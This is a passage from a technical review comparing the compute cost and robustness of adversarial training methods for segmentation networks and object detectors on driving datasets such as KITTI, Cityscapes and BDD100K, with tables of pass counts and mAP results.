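ATTA-1 was 15 times as fast as PGD-10, but reusing perturbations explains only part of the difference. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per image as PGD-10 but was 2.9 times as fast, most likely because Zheng and colleagues trained it for only 40 epochs. The remaining factor of 5.1 comes from cutting ten steps to one, and is close to the 5.5 we would expect from counting passes. The shorter schedule may also explain some of the higher robustness, since Dolatabadi and colleagues found that halving the epochs raised robust accuracy.

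On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, two-step ATTA was about as robust as the free method (43.51% against 43.40% accuracy under PGD-100), but its clean accuracy was almost four points lower.

On Cityscapes, ATTA-1 would take two passes per image instead of four for PGD-3. But the perturbations would build up more slowly than on CIFAR-10, where each crop includes most of the image and the attack improves most of the perturbation in every epoch. A 449×449 crop covers 38% of a half-size Cityscapes image, so the attack would update the perturbation at a given pixel about once every 2.6 epochs.

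ATTA discards its saved perturbations every ten epochs because some were made when the model's weights were very different. In that time, the perturbation at a Cityscapes pixel would be updated only about four times. Resetting every 26 epochs would allow ten updates, and the weights might not change too much between resets because Cityscapes epochs are short. With batches of 16, 26 epochs contain about 4,800 weight updates, compared with 3,900 in ten CIFAR-10 epochs with batches of 128.

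Random resizing is harder to undo than a crop or flip. If neighbouring pixels have perturbations of +8 and −8, shrinking the image can average them to zero, and enlarging it again won't bring them back. Rotation also blends neighbouring pixels. Halmosi and colleagues used both resizing and rotation in their Cityscapes training, so a team adopting ATTA would need to limit them or accept weaker starting points.

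### Saving an adversarial dataset

A team could make the adversarial images once and reuse them in every epoch. With PGD-7 and 400 epochs, this would take 407 passes per image, 7 for the attack and 400 for training, instead of 3,200. At one byte per colour value, an uncompressed copy takes about 10.5 GB for KITTI, 18.7 GB for Cityscapes and 194 GB for the BDD100K detection set. Each copy would fit on an ordinary drive, and the Cityscapes copy would fit in the memory of many servers.

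The weakness of this approach is that the attack no longer follows the network as it changes. Gupta and colleagues tested one of their robust CIFAR-10 networks on images altered to fool other networks:

| Test images | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 87.9 |
| Altered to fool an ordinary network | 86.7 |
| Altered to fool separately trained robust networks | 65.7 and 69.4 |
| Altered to fool the network itself | 49.7 |

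Adversarial images made with an ordinary network were almost harmless to the robust one. A perturbed copy of Cityscapes made with an ordinary PSPNet would probably have the same problem, since a new network trained on it could learn to handle the saved perturbations and remain vulnerable to new ones. Saved examples from a robust network would be harder, but they also wouldn't change as the new network adapted to them.

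As a compromise, a team can remake the dataset every *R* epochs, which takes an average of 1 + *K*/*R* passes per image. For PGD-7 and *R* = 5, that is 2.4 passes instead of 8. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that examples stay effective for at least three epochs, but their network trained on fresh attacks in between. A network that trains on the same saved examples for five epochs may learn to resist them sooner.

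Lossy compression can weaken the saved examples further. JPEG, the format in which BDD100K distributes its images, splits an image into 8×8 blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for the fine ones. At a typical quality setting of 75, the steps for brightness range from about 5 to 60.

If a perturbation randomly adds 8 to or subtracts 8 from each brightness value in a block, it changes the strength of each pattern by about 8. With a rounding step of 5, most of that change remains. With a step of 50, anything below 25 rounds to zero, so the change disappears wherever the original image has little fine detail. JPEG also alters the image itself, which can push some pixel values beyond the perturbation limit.

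Stronger perturbations survive compression better. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, JPEG compression protected ImageNet classifiers less as the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 16/255, especially for larger images. Those tests compressed the images before classification, so they are only indirect evidence about saved training data. A lossless format such as PNG avoids compression loss, but the noise-like perturbations make the files larger.

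Saved examples can still serve as data augmentation alongside fresh attacks. They add variety without requiring more attack computation, and they may help against attackers who transfer perturbations from a similar network. A universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, could serve the same purpose and would take only a few megabytes to store.

Saved perturbations are probably most useful as starting points. As in ATTA, a team can adapt a saved perturbation to the current weights with one new attack step, which takes one pass. A team could also remake the adversarial dataset after the first reduction in the learning rate, when the weights begin to settle. Gupta and colleagues found that examples made after that point were much more effective against the finished network than earlier ones.

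## What does adversarial training cost for object detectors on KITTI and BDD100K?

A detector can need more attack passes per image than a segmentation network, because it has several losses and an attacker can target each one separately. With five attack steps per image, one KITTI detector took five times as long to train as usual. Some methods need less compute, but the best evidence for them comes from PASCAL VOC, and there are hardly any results for detectors under attack on BDD100K.

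### Why a detector has several losses

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, worked with YOLOv4, a fast detector that predicts all its boxes in one run through the network. Its training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The objectness loss, *L*<sub>obj</sub>, measures how well the network judges whether each candidate box contains an object. The localization loss, *L*<sub>loc</sub>, compares the position and shape of the boxes with the correct ones, and the classification loss, *L*<sub>cls</sub>, does the same for the class labels.

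An attack can raise the sum of the classification and localization losses, but their gradients may have opposite signs at the same pixel. Suppose the gradient is +0.3 for classification and −0.2 for localization. The sum is +0.1, so PGD raises the pixel value, which increases the classification loss but reduces the localization loss. Zhang and Wang (2019) dealt with this conflict in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* by attacking either classification or localization, whichever does more harm.

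The simplest way to find the more harmful attack is to run both. With *M* losses and *K* steps for each, the attacks take *MK* passes. The program then has to run each finished image forward once to see which has the highest total loss, at a third of a pass per image. Adding the weight update gives

$$C = 1 + MK + \tfrac{M}{3}$$

For two losses and three steps, the total is 1 + 6 + 0.7 = 7.7 passes per image. Attacking the summed loss takes only the usual *K*+1 passes, because a single backward computation covers all its parts.

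| Attack steps | Summed loss, full passes | Two separate losses, full passes | Summed loss, two-thirds rule | Two separate losses, two-thirds rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 15.0 |

Both attacks can share the forward computation on the starting image, which saves a little work. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write Zhang and Wang's objective in a form that needs less computation. They take the larger of the two losses for each object and add these up, so one backward computation per step is enough.

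### The objectness attack on KITTI

Choi and Tian split the 7,481 labelled KITTI images in half for training and validation, and trained YOLOv4 for 50 epochs to detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Without an attack, the model reached an mAP of 80.10, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the real one by at least 50%. A PGD-10 attack on the objectness loss, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, lowered the mAP to 28.43. Attacking only the localization loss lowered it to 75.99, and attacking only the classification loss lowered it to 77.46.

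Attacking the sum of all three losses left 28.63, almost the same as attacking objectness alone, probably because objectness supplies most of the sum's gradient. YOLOv4 makes many candidate boxes, most of them empty, and the objectness loss has a term for every one, while the classification loss counts only boxes that contain objects.

For adversarial training, Choi and Tian took one FGSM step on each of the three losses, kept the resulting image with the highest total loss, and updated the weights on that image and the original together. This takes six passes, with three for the attacks, one for choosing the image and two for the update. They compared it under PGD-10 at 4/255 with variants that needed less computation. The table gives pass counts on the assumption that every variant also trained on the original images.

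| Loss attacked in training | Passes per image | mAP, objectness attack | mAP, summed-loss attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 28.43 | 28.63 |
| Localization | 3 | 37.86 | 37.61 |
| Classification | 3 | 39.29 | 39.70 |
| Sum of all three | 3 | 39.65 | 40.65 |
| Worse of classification and localization | 4.7 | 36.13 | 35.94 |
| Worst of all three | 6 | 42.26 | 41.86 |
| Objectness | 3 | 49.43 | 48.83 |

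Attacking the objectness loss alone took half as many passes as attacking all three losses separately and scored 7 points higher. Over 50 epochs, it takes about 560,000 passes, compared with 1.1 million for separate attacks and 187,000 for ordinary training. On a set of traffic images from COCO, separate attacks did best, but only by 0.2 points over attacking the sum of the losses, so the results on both datasets give little reason to attack the losses separately.

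The robustness of the objectness-trained network is uncertain. The two tests in the table amount to nearly the same attack, and Choi and Tian did not test their defended networks against attacks on classification or localization alone. Training also gave original and altered images equal weight, and Cityscapes networks trained on that mixture had almost no robustness to strong attacks. Choi and Tian do not report clean mAP for the defended networks, so the effect of the defense on accuracy on unaltered images is unknown.

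### One perturbation for every object in an image

Attacking each object separately would multiply the passes again, since an image with ten objects would need ten attacks of *K* steps. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, avoid this by making one "universal" perturbation per image that attacks all its objects at once.

The method weights each object according to how many of its class the image contains, so that a common class doesn't dominate. For example, if an image contains nine cars and one pedestrian, a weight of one ninth per car and one for the pedestrian would give both classes equal influence. The weighting adds almost no computation. Chen and colleagues trained with PGD-10, partly to limit training time. Each image therefore takes 11 passes, however many objects it contains.

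Li and colleagues retested this method and Zhang and Wang's on PASCAL VOC, using Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Their attacks took 20 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) at 50% overlap.

| Training | Backbone | Unaltered | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-weighted attack |
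| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Summed loss | Ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | Ordinary | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Class-aware method | Ordinary | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Summed loss | Robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | Robust | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Class-aware method | Robust | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

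With the same backbone, the three adversarial methods score within about 1.5 points of each other under every attack, so the plain summed loss is a sensible default for a team that wants to limit the number of passes.

The same tests exposed a much worse problem with AARD, a detector defence from 2022. Its developers had reported an mAP of 41.5 under a classification attack, but Li and colleagues measured 0.7. They used the released network and the same perturbation limit, and changed only the attack's step size, from the whole limit to a quarter of it. Choi and Tian's test already used the smaller step size, so it doesn't have this flaw.

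### Detectors that use several frames

Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, trained a detector that takes four video frames, half a second apart, and finds the objects in the last one. They used KITTI and nuScenes, a larger driving dataset. Four KITTI frames at 1224×370 have 1.8 million pixels, close to one full Cityscapes image, so even without adversarial training, each pass takes several times as much computation as a pass on a single frame.

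Training with five PGD steps took five times as long as ordinary training on both KITTI and BDD100K. This is between the 4.3 times predicted by the two-thirds rule and the six times predicted by the full count. The measurements for most classifiers also fell between the two predictions.

Training used a separate perturbation for each sequence, shared by all four frames. Sharing it doesn't reduce the number of passes, because the network still has to process every frame. Altering only the later frames might save some computation. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that the frames just before the current one matter most to an attack. Because each frame goes through its own early layers, the program could process the unaltered frames once and reuse their features in every attack step, though nobody has tried this in training.

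### What a universal pattern saves

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested with universal perturbations, which are made to work across a whole dataset. Their attack starts with an empty pattern, adds it to every image and updates only the pattern. They made noise that covers the whole frame and patches of 71×71 pixels, which cover about 1% of the image. An attacker could print such a patch and put it in a street.

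The table shows training times for car and pedestrian detectors, relative to ordinary training. The FGSM figure is a pass count.

| Dataset | Training | Time | mAP, unaltered | mAP, universal patch | mAP, universal noise at 5/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | Ordinary | 1 | 50.93 | 4.36 | 34.49 |
| KITTI | PGD-5 with patches | 5 | 50.86 | 44.18 | 23.88 |
| KITTI | PGD-5 with noise | 5 | 41.95 | 27.90 | 41.95 |
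| nuScenes | Ordinary | 1 | 27.55 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| nuScenes | PGD-5 with patches | 5 | 28.69 | 17.95 | 7.02 |
| nuScenes | PGD-5 with noise | 5 | 27.10 | 12.83 | 25.78 |
| nuScenes | Reused patches | About 1 | 27.24 | 9.13 | 6.01 |
| nuScenes | FGSM with a random start | 2 | 27.51 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

Training on noise lowered clean mAP by 9 points on KITTI but by less than half a point on nuScenes. The nuScenes training set has 14 times as many sequences, which may explain the difference, since robust networks need more data than ordinary ones.

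A team can shorten adversarial training by making universal patches in advance and reusing them. Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a pool of patches against the ordinary detector and added a random one to the training images half of the time. Training took about as long as usual, but it gave half as much protection against new patches as training with PGD-5.

That time doesn't include making the pool of patches. Each universal patch took 100 epochs over half of the nuScenes training sequences, or about as much computation as 33 ordinary training epochs by the two-thirds rule. PGD-5 added the equivalent of 400 epochs to a 100-epoch run, so making a pool of 12 patches would cancel the saving unless the team had already made them to test its ordinary detector.

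Training can also update the pattern as the network learns. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe universal adversarial training, an earlier method for classifiers, which saves computation by carrying one shared pattern over from batch to batch and improving it with a single FGSM step each time. The same backward pass supplies the weight update, so the method adds almost nothing to the training time. A related method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch into groups and makes one perturbation per group. It probably saves few passes, because every attack step still needs a gradient from every image in the group.

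Single-step training failed completely here. Under universal noise, the FGSM-trained network scored even lower than the undefended one. Pavlitskaya and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic overfitting. Choi and Tian's single-step networks did gain robustness on KITTI. The method's success may depend on the detector and the loss, or the PGD-10 attack may have had too few steps to reveal a failure.

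A universal pattern is also much easier to resist than an attack on a particular image. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran 1,000 attack steps against a single nuScenes sequence, noise removed all of the adversarially trained network's detections, while a patch left several cars detected. They consider universal attacks more realistic, which is reasonable for printed patches. But adding noise to the whole frame requires access to the camera images, and an attacker with that access might be able to alter each image separately.

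### Robust backbones and free training

The robust rows in the PASCAL VOC table use a ResNet-50 backbone from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, much as PIR-AT does for segmentation. For Faster R-CNN with the summed loss, Li and colleagues' recipe raised clean mAP by 11 points and mAP under the classification attack by 13. The recipe also changes the training algorithm and updates the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Using the full rate for the backbone removed most of the advantage, reducing mAP under the classification attack from 32.2 to 21.2.

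Adversarial pretraining takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, since most ImageNet runs use two or three attack steps. Using the extra computation to train the detector for longer is a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues trained detectors from ordinary backbones for ten times as long, robustness levelled off well below that of the short runs with a robust backbone. As with segmentation, most teams can skip the pretraining by using public robust backbones.

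The detector training itself was cheap because Li and colleagues used the free method, with four repeats per batch. They also trained the same detector with PGD-10, starting from the same robust backbone:

| Training | Time, in standard schedules | mAP, unaltered | Classification attack | Localization attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, 4 repeats | 2 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| PGD-10 | 20 | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 |

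A tenfold saving with no visible loss is better than the free method's result on CIFAR-10, where it needed as many passes as PGD-7. The robust backbone may explain this, because it leaves the detector less robustness to learn. But the test attack had only 20 steps, so a longer one might still reveal a difference between the two methods.

The free method works only if the attack and the weight update use the same loss. Pavlitskaya and colleagues ruled it out because their attack needed a different one. When their noise attack raised the ordinary loss, the detector reported many objects that weren't there, so they switched the attack to a loss that makes the detector miss real objects. A team concerned mainly about missed pedestrians would face the same problem.

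Li and colleagues also reduced computation by making the detector's backbone slightly deeper and its detection layers narrower. This cut Faster R-CNN from 209 to 170 billion operations per image, a 19% reduction that applies to every attack step as well as to the weight update. Robustness on COCO improved by about a point. But the changed backbone needed its own adversarial pretraining, so a team couldn't simply download a pretrained backbone of a standard design.

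Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* that an attacker can prepare perturbations on one detector and use them on another that shares its public backbone. Li and colleagues confirmed that perturbations transfer more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors with different ones.

None of these experiments used driving data, where small objects are a particular concern. On COCO, the robust Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored 22.2 on large objects under attack but only 5.6 on small ones, using the stricter metric that averages over ten overlap thresholds.

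### Limiting sensitivity instead of attacking

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, published in July 2026, avoid adversarial examples in training altogether. They limit how much the network's output can change when its input changes. If *g* is the network and δ the perturbation, the limit is

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where *L* is called the Lipschitz constant and the double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose *L* is 1 and the perturbation has a length of 0.5. The class scores can then move by a total length of at most 0.5, which is too little to overturn a lead of 2 points for the correct class.

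The constants of successive layers multiply, so keeping each at 1 keeps the constant of the whole chain at 1. The program recalculates each layer's weights at every forward pass to meet this condition. Lébé and colleagues applied this method to SSD, a simple one-stage detector, but left the layers that predict box positions unconstrained. The resulting detector, LipSSD, therefore gives no guarantee about the final boxes.

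Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, which is similar to adversarial training with FGSM on every image and shorter than with PGD-3. The finished detector runs at normal speed, but the constraint means training can't start from the usual pretrained weights.

On KITTI, they compared the ordinary SSD with LipSSD and with SLipSSD, a less strict version, using perturbations with a length of at most 1:

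| Network on KITTI | mAP, unaltered | Classification attack | Localization attack | Vanishing attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

The gains were large and clean performance fell very little, but the attack was much more limited than Choi and Tian's. At 1024×1024, an image has 3.1 million values. A perturbation of length 1 can change all of them by only 0.14/255, or about 1,000 of them by 8/255. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 28. When Lébé and colleagues allowed a length of 3, LipSSD's score under the localization attack fell from 70.4 to 48.9.

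They made the comparison with adversarial training only on PASCAL VOC, using Zhang and Wang's method and perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 5. On the 300×300 images, that is enough to change every pixel value by about 2.5/255, which makes the test much harder than the one on KITTI.

| Network on PASCAL VOC | mAP, unaltered | Classification attack | Localization attack | Vanishing attack | Mislabelling attack |
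| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

SLipSSD alone was far less robust than the adversarially trained SSD, so it can't replace adversarial training at this strength. Combining the two improved robustness to the vanishing and mislabelling attacks, which were not used in training, but slightly reduced it for the two attacks that were. Lébé and colleagues don't give the training time for the combination. It may be less than double that of adversarial training alone, because the weights stay fixed during an attack and the program could reuse the recalculated weights.

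### What researchers have run on BDD100K

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) reports ordinary training of YOLOv5s, a small detector, on all 70,000 BDD100K images for 300 epochs, which takes 21 million passes. The same schedule would take 84 million passes with PGD-3 on the summed loss and 161 million with separate attacks on two losses. At the speeds Goodwin and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 classifier, 300 epochs on full-size images would take one V100 about 15 days without an attack and 106 days with PGD-7.

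That detector was trained on ordinary images and used as a target for universal patches. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors Using Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) did use adversarial examples in training on BDD100K. Its method trains Faster R-CNN on original and altered images, with an extra loss that pulls the features of the two versions together. Each image therefore takes *K*+2 passes.

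Clean mAP rose from 43.04 to 47.94, and the average over 19 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and frost, rose from 31.11 to 36.71. However, mAP fell by 10 points under simulated snow and by 6 under fog. Kotyan and Vargas did not attack the finished detector. Common corruptions don't depend on the network, whereas an attack searches for the change that harms it most, so a detector can handle corruptions and still fail under attack. The results support using adversarial examples as data augmentation, but they don't show whether the detector is robust to PGD.

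A short fine-tuning run would take much less compute than 300 epochs. *SABER* (2025) fine-tuned BEVDet, which detects objects in three dimensions from several cameras, for two epochs with 10% of the training data replaced by PGD-20 examples. Counting the attack in both epochs, this takes about six passes per image, or 420,000 passes on a dataset the size of BDD100K. The detector still lost much of its score when a specially designed object appeared in the scene, even though the object had been optimized against the original network. This is weak evidence of what a longer, fully adversarial run could achieve, because few of the training images were adversarial and the test used a different kind of attack.

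These BDD100K and BEVDet experiments all use camera images. Lidar detectors take a set of measured points as input, and an attack can move, add or remove points, so the perturbation limits in pixel values and the compute figures per pixel don't apply to them.

For camera-based detectors, Li and colleagues' recipe would take little enough compute to be a practical first test on BDD100K. Training for their 24 epochs with the free method would take 1.7 million passes, compared with 18.5 million for PGD-10. Attacking 1,000 held-out images with PGD-100 on each of the classification, localization and summed losses would add 300,000 passes.
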